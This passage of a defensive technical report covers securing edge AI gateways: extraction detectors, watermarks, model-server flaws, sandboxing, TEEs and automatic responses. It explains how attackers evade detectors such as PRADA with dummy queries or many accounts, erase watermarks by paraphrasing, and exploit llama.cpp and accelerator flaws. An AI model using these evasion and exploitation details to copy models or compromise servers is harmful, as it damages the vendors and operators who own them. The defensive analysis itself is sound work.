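W = (Σ aᵢd₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

where d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, d̄ is the mean, and the constants aᵢ depend on where the i-th smallest of n normally distributed values would be expected to fall. W is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes. PRADA reports an attack if W falls below a threshold δ. Harmless photographs tend to lie at varied distances from one another, whereas an attacker who changes every image by the same step produces many nearly equal distances.

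With δ = 0.96, PRADA detected the two gradient-based attacks on the digit classifier after 120 and 130 queries and raised no false alarms. But both attacks had begun with 100 real images, and the better of the two copies already agreed with the target 82.9 percent of the time. Blocking the attacker at that point would have prevented only the last 15 points of agreement.

The road-sign model was harder to protect. At δ = 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed the attack that produced the most effective adversarial examples. At 0.94, it caught this attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms on sequences of photographs taken while approaching the same sign. Warehouse staff who photograph one shelf from several positions would produce similar sequences.

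PRADA also needs a lot of memory for larger images. For a client that sent 6,000 small road-sign images, it stored 3,025 of them in 28.1 megabytes. The same number of uncompressed 224-by-224-pixel photographs would take about 455 megabytes per client, so a gateway would have to store scaled-down copies.

An attacker who knows how PRADA works can mix in dummy queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate that the attacker would need three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. In the road-sign case with the lowest overhead, 6,680 useful queries needed 19,986 dummy ones. With a quota of two queries a second, the dummy queries would lengthen the attack from about 56 minutes to 3.7 hours. The attacker may need even more of them, because the estimate assumes that the attacker can produce images at exactly the right distances, and several simple ways of doing so failed.

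Copying the model is easier with real photographs. *D-ADD* shows that PRADA does not detect KnockoffNets, an attack that queries the target with natural images, even ones from an unrelated collection. An attacker can also divide the queries among several identities. PRADA doesn't test a client's first 100 distances, so ten identities could send 50 photographs each without being tested. SEAT, a later detector that looks for pairs of similar queries, forced attackers to use as many as 65 accounts to make one copy, according to Hooda and colleagues. The warehouse has issued far fewer than 65 certificates.

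Detectors for language models have the same blind spot. Liu and colleagues tested PRADA, SEAT and a third method, MMD, which measures how much a batch of 50 questions differs from normal traffic. MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 batches from QEDKS, whose generated questions follow recognisable templates, while PRADA flagged none. Against SeqKD, which draws its questions from an existing collection of mostly real users' prompts, no detector flagged more than one batch in 20. MMD and SEAT raised no false alarms, but the test included only four harmless batches, too few to rule out even a 50 percent false-alarm rate.

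### Making clients solve puzzles

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making clients do computational work before they can read an answer. In a typical puzzle, the server sends a random challenge, and the client must find a number that, when hashed with the challenge, gives a result starting with k zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, but the server can check the solution with one hash. The answers stay accurate, so an attacker who does the work gets as good a copy as they would without the puzzles.

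A puzzle of fixed difficulty is a poor fit for edge systems because honest clients may be much weaker than the attacker. Suppose k = 20, which takes about a million attempts. A battery-powered sensor that computes 10,000 hashes a second would need 105 seconds per answer, and a tablet that computes a million hashes a second would need one second. An attacker whose graphics processor computes a billion hashes a second would need a millisecond.

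The proposal therefore adjusts the difficulty to each account's estimated information leakage, so that ordinary users get easy puzzles. It estimates leakage with PATE, a framework that compares the votes of several models trained on separate parts of the training data. Running several extra models for every query is impractical on a gateway that takes 20 milliseconds to run one. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) mentions entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, as another way to estimate leakage. It also warns that the difficulty is hard to calibrate because the defender needs to know what legitimate use looks like.

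Delaying the attacker in the example by one second per answer takes k = 30, but if the guard wrongly gave this puzzle to the tablet, the tablet would need about 18 minutes to solve it. An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts to keep each account's estimated leakage low. On an edge system, the guard can achieve much the same aim by refilling a suspicious client's token bucket more slowly, which uses none of a weak client's computation or battery power.

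### Marking answers to prove copying later

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's answers that the owner can look for in a suspected copy. It doesn't prevent copying, but it might help the owner win a legal claim. In one common scheme for language models, a secret key and the preceding words select part of the vocabulary at each step, and the model slightly favours words from that part. If the favoured part is a share γ of the vocabulary, and g of the T words in a text belong to it, the owner can calculate

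z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 1,000 words should contain about 250 favoured words. A text with 300 has z = 3.65, and an unmarked text would score that high or higher by chance about 0.01 percent of the time. The owner hopes a model trained on marked answers will pick up the same preference for favoured words.

Liu and colleagues found little sign of this after 1,000 queries. They tested this scheme and two others on copies trained on marked answers and copies trained on unmarked ones. For the SeqKD copy, the test for favoured words gave p-values (the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance) of 0.32 with marked answers and 0.36 without, neither of which is evidence of a watermark. For the QEDKS copy, the p-value was about 0.000000025 in both cases, so an owner relying on that test would have claimed to find a watermark even in the copy trained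 on unmarked answers. The other two schemes gave no convincing evidence either.

More queries might leave a stronger trace, but an attacker can try to erase the trace by rewriting the answers before training. In a separate run, automatic paraphrasing weakened the scheme's signal and lowered the copy's accuracy from 58.1 to 56.1 percent. Translating the answers into French and back weakened the signal further but lowered accuracy to 48.6 percent. The signal was too weak to count as proof even before any rewriting, so these results are a weak test of whether rewriting works.

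DuFFin leaves the model's answers unchanged and compares how the original and a suspected copy respond to a fixed set of questions. It scored 0.167 at telling copies from unrelated models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was below chance because several unrelated models agreed with the original more often than the real copies did.

If a classifier returns only labels, its owner can't hide a subtle pattern in its answers. The owner would instead have to give deliberately wrong answers to a few secretly chosen inputs, which is too risky for a safety system.

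### One gateway and a fleet

For the warehouse gateway, the most practical controls are to send outside clients labels without scores, give each client a certificate and set a daily quota. These controls need little memory or computation and still slow down an attacker who knows about them. A detector such as SEAT could add evidence of an attack if it compares small fingerprints instead of full photographs. Puzzles, misleading noise and deliberate errors would cause honest clients more trouble than their protection is worth.

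A vendor with thousands of identical gateways has a harder problem, because an attacker who sends 50 photographs to each of 200 gateways collects 10,000 answers. The gateways could report the number of queries per credential to the vendor, who would then see if a contractor's key was in use at 200 sites. If the attacker uses different credentials, the gateways would have to share fingerprints of the queries. Customers may object, particularly if they compete with one another.

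Sharing records doesn't help when the attacker owns one of the devices, because the owner can disconnect it from the vendor and may be able to disable its guard. The attacker could then send 100,000 queries in 33 minutes at the warehouse gateway's full speed of 50 images a second.

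## Isolating the model from the rest of the device and network

An attacker who controls a gateway may not need to query the model, because the gateway stores the complete model as a file. An attacker who takes over the model server also endangers everything the server can reach, including the conveyor's controls in the warehouse example.

Sandboxing restricts what the model server can do, which protects the device and network if the server is compromised. It doesn't stop an intruder who controls the device's operating system from copying the model. Keeping the model secret from that intruder requires encryption and protected hardware. Sandboxing is still needed, because encrypting the model file doesn't restrict what a compromised server can do.

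### Memory flaws in model servers

*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes ten security flaws in llama.cpp, the engine inside Ollama and many other programs that run language models locally. Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, presented the flaws in August at the hacking conference DEF CON 34. Programmers manage llama.cpp's memory by hand, so a mistake can make the program read or write memory that it has already released or never owned. An attacker can sometimes use such a mistake to crash the program, read its secret data or run code inside it.

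Attackers can reach two of the ten flaws with a web request, but only if the operator has turned on an option that unloads the model when the server is idle. The option saves memory, so operators of small machines have good reason to use it. The server has no login by default. The attack is unreliable, though. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* notes that the request must arrive in a short interval while the server is going to sleep. Tokarev and Itach gained partial control of a memory access about once in 100 attempts, and did not run their own code on the server.

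When they checked on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unfixed, including both of these, and they have published their own patches for all five. Red Hat's bug tracker (2026) still listed no corrected version for one of the two server flaws on 12 August. Operators should leave the idle option off until they have confirmed that their build contains a fix. Attackers need a different form of access to exploit the other eight flaws. One of them requires the ability to write to the folder where the server saves its state, according to Red Hat's *Bug 2512355 (CVE-2026-43630)* (2026).

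In 2026, researchers also reported at least four flaws in llama.cpp's optional RPC server, which spreads one model over several machines. Updates fixed two of them (NVD, *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*; Averlon, *CVE-2026-39909*). The report to the developers about another was closed automatically for inactivity (Intruder, *CVE-2026-78147*, 2026). According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), the latest lets an attacker without a login crash the server or possibly run code on it. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) dates the fix to 24 November. Edge devices often go unpatched for long periods, so the operator has to plan for a successful attack on the model server.

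An attacker can do serious harm without taking over the server. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw that let any client that could reach an Ollama server read its working memory, which can contain API keys and other users' conversations. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw.

Users of one server can also accidentally see each other's data. Researchers at the University of Maryland sent many overlapping requests to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used model servers, and found 16 flaws, ten of which the developers confirmed. In some cases one user's prompt appeared in another user's session, as Brachfeld reports in *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (2026). Sandboxing the server doesn't prevent this because both users share the same sandbox. A hospital could run separate servers for departments that must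 not see each other's records, but each server would need its own copy of the model in memory.

### Restricting the model server

The operating system already keeps ordinary processes from reading each other's memory. To use this protection, the operator runs the model server under its own user account. The account can read the model file and exchange data with the proxy, but it cannot open the gateway's private keys or send commands to the conveyor. The proxy should check each client's API key and remove it before forwarding the request. A leak like Ollama's then can't reveal the key, because the model server never receives it.

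The gateway can divide the work further by running the image decoder as a separate process that returns only a fixed-size array of pixels. Decoding an uploaded photograph runs complicated code on a file that the attacker chose, but it needs no network connection, stored files or access to the AI chip. A 1920 by 1080 colour image takes up 6.2 megabytes as an array of pixels, so copying 50 a second would move about 311 megabytes a second. The two processes can avoid most of this copying by sharing a block of memory that holds nothing else.

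A system-call filter limits which kernel operations a hijacked process can use. Programs use system calls to open files, start other programs and connect to the network. On Linux, a filter called seccomp checks each call against a list of allowed calls. If a call isn't on the list, seccomp blocks it or terminates the process. A model server needs many kinds of call while it starts but fewer afterwards, so it can open its model file and network connection first and then apply a strict filter to itself. The filter adds little delay because the server spends nearly all its time on arithmetic. It can't check which file a program opens, so the operator also needs file-access rules from a system such as SELinux or AppArmor.

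When Tokarev and Itach ran code inside an Android app based on an old llama.cpp sample, Android's own filters blocked shell commands. An attacker in the same position could still read the app's private files and stored passwords and use its network connection.

A container combines these restrictions with a separate view of the file system and network. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in the kernel or the container software can expose the whole machine. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports such a flaw in the software that lets containers use Nvidia chips. Nvidia has released a patch for the flaw, which could give attackers full control of the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker must also break through the software that separates it from the host. The extra kernel takes up memory, and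 giving a virtual machine access to the AI chip is difficult on many small boards.

A server can also disrupt the rest of the device by using up memory and processor time. Linux control groups can limit both for a group of processes. On a gateway with four cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, the operator might allow the model server 5 gigabytes and 300 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds. That is the equivalent of three cores, which leaves one for the guard and the conveyor software. If the server exceeds its memory limit, the kernel terminates a process in the server's own group. Without a limit, the kernel might terminate the guard instead. These quotas don't limit time on the AI chip and may not count memory that the chip's driver reserves, so the operator still needs caps on boxes and tokens.

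### AI chips that bypass the operating system

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic in neural networks. *Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026) examines seven accelerators, from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. The researchers found that a malicious program could make six of the seven perform privileged operations. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a component with broad permissions carries out a request for a program that lacks them. According to the study, the problem affects more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices. The vendors have acknowledged the findings.

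The attack undermines the assumption that a process can reach only its own memory. The main processor enforces this limit with page tables, which list the memory each process may use. According to Danduri's slides for an earlier talk, also titled *Speed Kills*, an accelerator may have one set of page tables for all processes and no record of which process sent which command. A hijacked model server might then use the accelerator to read the guard's keys, even though the kernel would block a direct attempt. Containers depend on the same separation between processes. A system-call filter can't simply block the accelerator either, because the server needs it for normal work.

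Some devices have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that checks memory accesses by accelerators and other components. It can confine an accelerator to certain regions of memory. But if several processes use the accelerator and it can access all their regions, the IOMMU won't stop one process from reaching another's memory through the accelerator.

This attack requires running a program on the device, so a remote client can't carry it out directly. An attacker who had already used a memory flaw to run code in the model server would meet that requirement. This is a strong reason to keep the image decoder away from the accelerator, because a malicious photograph that took over the decoder would then not be enough to carry out the attack.

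Danduri attributes the weakness to a preference for speed. Vendors let applications communicate with the accelerator through shared memory, which avoids the delay of going through the kernel. The slides propose that the driver check every command, or that the accelerator ask the main processor to confirm each memory region before using it. Danduri and Machiry tested an on-demand check in a simulator, where it added about 15 percent to the running time. If the warehouse detector slowed by that much, each image would take 23 milliseconds instead of 20. The gateway could then process about 43 images a second, leaving room for three queries a second instead of ten alongside the camera frames.

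### Limiting what a compromised device can contact

Because an intruder may get past every barrier inside the gateway, the conveyor's control software is safer on a separate machine. The network can then limit what the gateway is able to do to it. Segmentation divides a network into parts and puts a switch or firewall between them that allows only listed connections. The warehouse might use these rules:

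| Device | Connections it may open |
|---|---|
| Camera | The gateway's video port |
| Tablet or contractor's app | The gateway's proxy |
| Gateway | The vendor's update server, and the conveyor controller for "run" and "stop" signals |
| Conveyor controller | None |

Devices in the same segment can normally contact each other without passing through the firewall, so the switch also has to block traffic between cameras. A hijacked camera could then attack the gateway's video software, but not the other cameras or the office network.

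A separate device must enforce the rules that restrict the gateway, since an intruder with full control of the gateway can delete any firewall rules set on it. Outbound limits would also have helped against the Ollama leak. The Hacker News explains that the attacker retrieves the leaked memory by having the server upload it elsewhere. A gateway that can connect only to one update server could not make that upload.

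Segmentation doesn't stop an attacker from abusing the connections it permits. A hijacked gateway can send a "run" signal while someone is standing beside the belt, so the warehouse still needs the light barrier.

### Quarantining a server or device

Quarantine is a much stricter set of limits that the guard imposes automatically once it has enough evidence that something is compromised. For a model server, it could work as follows:

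1. The proxy stops forwarding outside requests to the server.
2. The guard freezes the server's process and blocks its network connections.
3. The guard saves the logs and, if there is room, a copy of the process's memory for investigators.
4. The guard terminates the process and starts a new one from a read-only copy of the software, at first only for camera frames.

At 100 megabytes a second, a gateway would need 50 seconds to save a server's 5 gigabytes of memory to a storage card. If the gateway had 8 gigabytes of memory in total, it couldn't run a new 5-gigabyte server until it had removed the old one. The operator therefore has to decide in advance whether keeping evidence is worth the delay.

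Restarting the server removes an intruder's code if it exists only in memory, but the flaw remains. Outside requests should stay blocked until someone has installed a fix or turned off the vulnerable feature.

If the whole gateway may be compromised, its own guard can't be trusted, so another device, such as a management server, has to instruct the network switch to move the gateway to an isolated segment. The gateway should still be able to reach the update server from there, or a technician may have to drive to a remote site to repair it. The gateway may also need to renew a short-lived certificate while it is isolated.

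The safety function must keep working while the model is isolated. In the warehouse, the controller could let the belt run only while it receives a fresh "run" signal from the gateway every 0.3 seconds. Quarantining the gateway would cut off the signal and stop the belt. The light barrier, the emergency stop button and the alarm that calls staff should not depend on the gateway. A hospital can switch off its language model more easily, if staff can still open the documents it was searching. A moving vehicle can't just shut down its perception computer, so it needs a separate system that can bring it to a safe stop.

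### Encrypting and signing model files

Many developers ship model files without protection. Nayan and colleagues' *SoK* cites a 2019 study that examined 16,500 Android apps and extracted 211 models, of which only 19.2 percent were encrypted. A later study of three app stores found that the share of models with no protection ranged from 34 to 76 percent. These figures are several years old and cover phone apps, so they are only a rough guide to gateways.

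To bind a model to one device, the vendor encrypts the file with a random key, then encrypts that key with a second key that only the device's chip holds. Someone who copies the file to another machine can't decrypt it. Decryption adds little processing time because the device decrypts the model once, when loading it. At 1 gigabyte a second, a 440-megabyte model would take less than half a second.

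Encrypting the model file with a device-specific key protects the model on a stolen storage card, but not on a running device that an intruder controls. As Nayan and colleagues point out, a readable copy of the model has to be in memory when the program uses it, however well the vendor encrypted the file. Device-specific keys are also less useful if the vendor ships the same model on every device.

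Signing protects a model from tampering. The vendor signs a hash of the file, and the device checks the signature before any other code reads the file. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) lists several flaws in the llama.cpp code that reads model files, one of which it rates critical. If the device rejects unsigned files first, an outsider's malformed file never reaches that code. The signed data should include a version number so an attacker can't reinstall an old model with known weaknesses.

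Operators should test the check on model files by giving the device a file with one altered byte. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* (2026) describes a signature check in Ollama's Windows updater that ran but accepted everything. A check on model files could fail in the same way.

### Secure boot and attestation

An intruder who can replace the operating system can also remove the signature check. Secure boot prevents this by checking the software in stages. Permanent code in the chip verifies the bootloader's signature, the bootloader verifies the kernel, and the kernel can verify the model server. If a signature is wrong, the device does not start that stage.

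With attestation, a device proves to someone else what software it has started. A vendor can require this proof before releasing the key to a model:

1. As the device starts, each stage computes the hash of the next component c and adds it to a running record m in protected hardware. The new record is H(m ‖ H(c)), where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two values. Changing any component changes the final record.
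2. The vendor's server sends the device a random number.
3. The protected hardware signs the record and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved versions.
5. If they match, the server sends the model key, encrypted so that only this device can read it.

The random number keeps an attacker from reusing an old proof. But the record covers only what the device loaded at startup, so a server that an attacker hijacks an hour later still passes. Attestation also requires a connection, so a gateway that must restart during an internet outage needs a stored copy of the key, which makes it harder for the vendor to withdraw access.

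Both methods depend on sound hardware. The New Indian Express reports that Kaspersky found a flaw in the permanent startup code of several Qualcomm chips, which in some cases could give an attacker full control of the device. Manufacturers generally can't change such code once a chip has shipped. The newspaper also reports that researchers at ETH Zurich found a way to forge attestations on AMD server processors, and that AMD has since patched the flaw.

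### Running the model in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or change. Unlike file encryption, it can protect a model while the model is running. The most common version on phones and small boards is Arm's TrustZone.

The first obstacle to running a model inside TrustZone is memory. Manufacturers often reserve only tens of megabytes for TrustZone, because the main system can't use that memory. An image classifier with 4 million one-byte parameters fits easily, but a language model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter.

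Speed is often a greater problem. In *ASGARD*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that designs which keep the whole computation in a TEE either run only on the main processor or need substantial changes to vendors' closed software to use an accelerator. If the warehouse detector took ten times as long on the main processor, it would process only five images a second.

Some designs therefore put only a few layers of the network inside the TEE and run the rest on an accelerator outside it. An intruder who controls the operating system can then read the outside layers exactly, unless the design disguises them. The protected part may also be easy to work out. Suppose only the last layer is inside, and it turns 1,280 numbers h from the earlier layers into a probability for each label. For any two labels i and j,

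ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

where w and b are the hidden weights. The intruder can read h outside the TEE and see the probabilities in the answer. As with the factory gateway's fault model, the number of queries needed is one more than the number of inputs, so 1,281 suitable images are enough to reproduce the layer's behaviour. At 50 images a second, this takes 26 seconds. Returning only labels makes the calculation harder, but the intruder can still train a replacement for the missing layer and keep all the others.

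Attackers can also learn about a model from its timing, power use, memory traffic and similar signals. Nayan and colleagues list 14 such attacks. Five aim to recover only the model's architecture, and the other nine target its weights or overall behaviour. These attacks are hard to assess because 11 of the 14 have no public code and the team reproduced only two.

A better long-term solution is to extend the protected area to the accelerator. Moon and colleagues use virtualisation, the technology behind virtual machines, to build their TEE. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) say that extending TEEs to graphics processors and other accelerators is increasingly popular. An accelerator that keeps its data in ordinary memory has to encrypt the data and check it for tampering, which adds memory traffic. In simulations, *SeDA* (2025) reduced the overhead of this protection by 12.29 percent for an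 edge accelerator.

Most of this research is still far from everyday use. Of the five defences Nayan and colleagues list that run models in TEEs, three had public code, and the team could reproduce only two. More generally, they found that published defences may perform worse on real models than their papers report. Research priorities also seem uneven, since only a quarter of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed concerned theft of intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. According to the microcontroller survey they cite, secure boot and hardware protection against reading out memory are practical, but the more demanding forms of obfuscation are not.

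Secure boot, signed models and encrypted storage are realistic today for the warehouse gateway. Its TEE is more useful for protecting private keys than for running the detector. A key takes up less than a kilobyte, and the gateway needs it only when it opens a connection or loads a model.

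## Choosing automatic responses and combining the controls

All the controls described so far produce evidence of a possible attack, such as a client emptying its token bucket, a filter flagging a photograph, the tracker reaching its cap, or the model server attempting a forbidden system call. The guard must then choose a response, often within a second and with nobody watching. A response that is too weak lets the attack continue, but one that is too strong may cut off honest clients and stop the conveyor more often than an attacker would.

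### From a signal to a temporary action

Tolay's framework for edge gateways treats this choice as a loop. At the warehouse, it would work as follows:

1. The guard collects signals, such as request rates, filter flags and running times.
2. It combines them into a risk score for each source and estimates how reliable the score is.
3. A policy compares the score with rules that also consider the device's importance, its recent alerts and any instruction from an administrator.
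4. The policy picks an action from a short list that the operator approved in advance.
5. The action has an expiry time. When that time comes, the guard lifts the restriction and checks that it is really gone.
6. The guard logs the score, the reason, the action, its start and end times, and the version of the detector.

The detector only supplies a score and cannot block anything itself. If it is wrong, or an attacker manipulates it, the worst result is that one of the approved actions runs for a limited time.

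Which actions are acceptable depends on how important the device is. Tolay suggests classes from standard to safety-critical, with narrower and shorter restrictions for more important devices. At the warehouse, the same score might justify blocking the contractor's app for ten minutes but only an alert for a camera, because blocking a camera stops the belt.

Tolay has not tested the framework, so nobody knows how quickly the loop would react on a small gateway, or whether restrictions would expire correctly while the gateway is under attack. Tolay proposes measuring both, along with how much legitimate traffic the guard blocks.

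The loop is also too slow for some attacks. The guard scores traffic after the first packets have passed, and the framework is not designed to block the first malicious packet. A single adversarial photograph will already have reached the detector by the time the guard scores the traffic, so size limits and computation caps have to apply all the time.

### What one alarm can justify

Suppose an on-site server receives a million legitimate queries and 100 attack queries a day. Its detector catches all 100 attacks but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the legitimate queries, which produces 1,000 false alarms. Only 100 of the 1,100 alarms, or about 9 percent, are real.

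*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives in this way. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment.

Whether an alarm justifies an action depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, B the harm that the action prevents if it is, and C the harm that the action causes if it is not. The action is worthwhile if

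p·B > (1 − p)·C, or B/C > (1 − p)/p

With 100 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, the right-hand side is 10. The action must therefore prevent more than ten times as much harm per real alarm as it causes per false one.

Logging passes this test because it doesn't affect honest clients. Delaying each flagged query by one second is also acceptable, since it would delay honest clients by about 17 minutes a day in total. Blocking the source of each flagged query for ten minutes is not acceptable, because honest clients would lose a total of 167 hours of access a day. Human review is impractical too, because checking 1,100 alarms at two minutes each would take 37 hours.

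Stronger actions are reasonable when there is more evidence of an attack. The odds that an alarm is real are 1 to 10. If the same source also triggers a signal that is 100 times as common in attacks as in normal use, the odds become 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent. This calculation requires the two signals to be independent in normal use. Two image filters would often fail on the same unusual photograph, whereas a filter flag and a series of failed logins are unlikely to share a cause.

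The guard can also count alarms per source. If 500 clients each send 2,000 queries a day, an honest client causes two false alarms a day on average. If these occur independently, an honest client would reach ten in a day about once in 21,500 client-days, or once every six weeks across all 500 clients. A client that sent all 100 attack queries would stand out, but an attacker who spread them over 50 accounts would add only two alarms to each and probably escape notice. Repeated frames would still distort the count.

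The table gives a possible set of rules for the warehouse, ordered by severity. The thresholds and times are assumptions that the operator would have to adjust using local records.

| Action | Evidence required | Duration | Effect on an honest client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Any signal | – | None |
| Slow the source down | One alarm | 10 minutes | A few seconds' wait per query |
| Return less detail | Three alarms in an hour | 1 hour | Labels without scores |
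| Block the source briefly | Ten alarms in a day, or two independent kinds of alarm | 10 minutes | No access to the query service |
| Quarantine the server or device | Strong evidence of a break-in, such as a failed signature check | Until a person has investigated | No query service for anyone, and possibly no camera processing |
| Switch to the fallback | Missing, late or untrustworthy results | Until the results are sound again | The belt stops |

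Switching to the fallback is the most disruptive action because it affects the whole site, but it shouldn't require proof of an attack. Missing video is equally dangerous whether an attacker or a loose cable caused it, so the belt has to stop in either case.

The fallback should trigger on faults that the gateway can observe directly, such as a missing frame, an invalid authentication tag or a full tracker. A statistical detector of adversarial images is a poor trigger because it would raise too many false alarms on the camera frames. Without such a detector, an adversarial frame that arrives on time with a valid tag won't trigger the fallback, so the light barrier has to protect against that case.

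### Attackers who trigger the guard on purpose

An automatic response gives attackers a new way to deny service. For example, an attacker can forge a camera's address so that the guard blocks the camera.

Attackers can provoke a quarantine too. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises small and medium-sized organisations to start with basic rules, such as watching for new outbound connections and spikes in processor use, and to quarantine automatically when a rule is triggered. This is a sensible way to contain ordinary malware on an office computer, but on a gateway that accepts uploads, a single photograph designed to slow the model down could cause the spike. If each quarantine lasted ten minutes, six such photographs an hour would keep the gateway offline all day, and no reasonable quota would block so few uploads.

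The fallback is exposed in the same way. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) studied systems that abstain when they can't prove that a model's answer is robust. An attacker who had planted a hidden weakness during training could make certification fail in almost all cases by adding a trigger pattern to an input. A remote client usually can't access the training process, so the experiment doesn't show that this attack would work over a network. The paper's advice on fallbacks applies more widely, however. A fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, because an attacker may trigger it every time.

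Suppose the hospital's server refuses to answer some questions and sends them to an information desk. If it refuses 1 percent of 2,000 questions a day, the desk receives 20, but it would receive all 2,000 if an attacker forced the server into fallback for every question. A search page that finds the relevant documents without a language model would handle that load much better.

An attacker may also target the guard's own resources. Tolay lists floods of alerts, full rule tables, full logs and more events than the system can explain to an administrator. Grouping repeated alerts and limiting the size of each table keep the guard running but lose some detail during an attack. A stream of false alarms may also lead staff to switch the guard off, which could be the attacker's goal.

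Authentication is the best protection against forged sources. As with quotas, the guard should verify a client's certificate before counting anything against that client, and it should restrict only that client. In the slow-photograph example, the time limit ends the request, and the guard then slows down or blocks the contractor's app while the gateway and its cameras keep running. An attacker who steals the app's certificate can still get the app blocked, but not other clients.

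Letting a restriction expire limits the harm if it was mistaken or provoked. This works well when the evidence is statistical, since an honest client regains access without having to contact anyone. But when the evidence is firm, such as a failed signature check on the model server, the server should stay offline until someone has examined it, because ten minutes of isolation will not repair the software.

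The safety fallback should not depend on the model, the gateway or the network. The Canadian guidance recommends hardware such as emergency stops and spring-return valves, which close automatically when power or control fails. At the warehouse, the light barrier is the independent fallback. It prevents injuries but not lost production, because an attacker who can repeatedly interrupt the video can still keep the belt stopped. If the site's safety assessment allows it, a better fallback is to run the belt slowly with the light barrier active, so that an interruption reduces output instead of stopping it.

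### Why the controls do not add up to a guarantee

Suppose three filters each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their misses were independent, only 0.1 percent of attacks would get past all three. An attacker who knows about the filters searches for inputs that pass all of them, so the misses coincide. Up to 10 percent of attacks could then get through, or more if the attacker also raises each filter's miss rate.

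Stages that stay within their own time caps can also take too long in total. The warehouse gateway processes 40 frames a second, so it has 25 milliseconds per frame on average. If the detector may take up to 22 milliseconds and the tracker up to 5, an attacker can push the total to 27 without exceeding either cap, and frames will pile up. The gateway therefore needs a limit on the total time per frame as well as on each stage.

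A control can also shift the damage elsewhere. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on systems in which one model's output decides which model runs next. Its main example was traffic monitoring, where a detector sends each person it finds to a face recogniser and each vehicle to a licence-plate reader. Reading a plate took about 32 times as much computation as processing a person. The attack altered images so that the detector reported large numbers of phantom vehicles and sent each one to the plate reader.

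The results below come from a version with fully trained models and runs of ten images.

| Condition | Images per second | Plate-reading requests processed | Requests dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, higher confidence threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, higher threshold and batching | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, batching and a limited queue | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
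| Attack, all three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

The higher threshold helped little because the attack produces phantom vehicles with high confidence. Batching, which processes several requests together, made each request faster but removed none. The limited queue restored more than half of the normal speed by discarding 96.7 percent of the requests. An operator who monitored only images per second would think the system had largely recovered.

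Li and colleagues conclude that a real installation would fail to record about 96 percent of the vehicles passing during an attack, but the test doesn't quite establish this. Every test image was hostile, and ten unaltered images produced only six requests, so nearly all the discarded requests must have been for phantom vehicles. The share of real vehicles lost would depend on where they stood in the queue, but heavy losses are likely because the queue has no way to favour them.

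The defences worked better when attacks were rare. With one hostile image in 100, the system with the higher threshold and batching processed 0.686 images per second, slightly more than the undefended system did without an attack. The plate reader still processed 806 requests on average instead of 64. A filter trained to recognise hostile images was less dependable. In five runs with one hostile image each, it caught the image in three, and in the other two the speed fell by more than half.

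Li and colleagues propose a work budget for each route through the system. Phantom vehicles could then use up the plate reader's budget but not the time reserved for other tasks. They did not test this, and the system would again have to discard some work once a budget was used up.

In the most relevant survey, a September 2026 review of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues found no full test of a defence. A full test would run an attack through at least two different kinds of processing stage and measure both the resources used and the final outcome, such as a collision or a completed task. TrackShield came closest, since its tests measured total running time and missed deadlines, but its caps protect only one stage. The survey covers only latency attacks, so full tests of defences against other attacks may exist.

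The final outcome in the warehouse is whether the belt stops in time. To test this, an operator could move a test dummy into the aisle while a tester who knows all the controls attacks the gateway. The operator would record how often the belt stops in time, how often it stops needlessly and how long recovery takes. The test should run with every control switched on, and again whenever an important threshold changes.

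### A time and memory budget for the warehouse gateway

The controls must also share one small computer's processor and memory. On the illustrative gateway, the model server's limits leave one processor core and 3 gigabytes of memory for everything else. Assuming the operating system takes 1 gigabyte, 2 gigabytes remain.

The detector has less spare capacity. Ten queries a second would use all the time the cameras leave free, so this plan accepts only five a second, which keeps a tenth of the detector's time in reserve.

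The table lists the controls in the order an input reaches them. The times are for the guard's single core, and all the figures in the last column are assumptions.

| Control | Time used per second | Memory | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet filter and allowlist | 3 ms | 10 MB | 0.5 microseconds per packet; memory |
| Encryption and authentication | 23 ms | 100 MB | 1 MB per photograph, 400 MB processed per second; memory |
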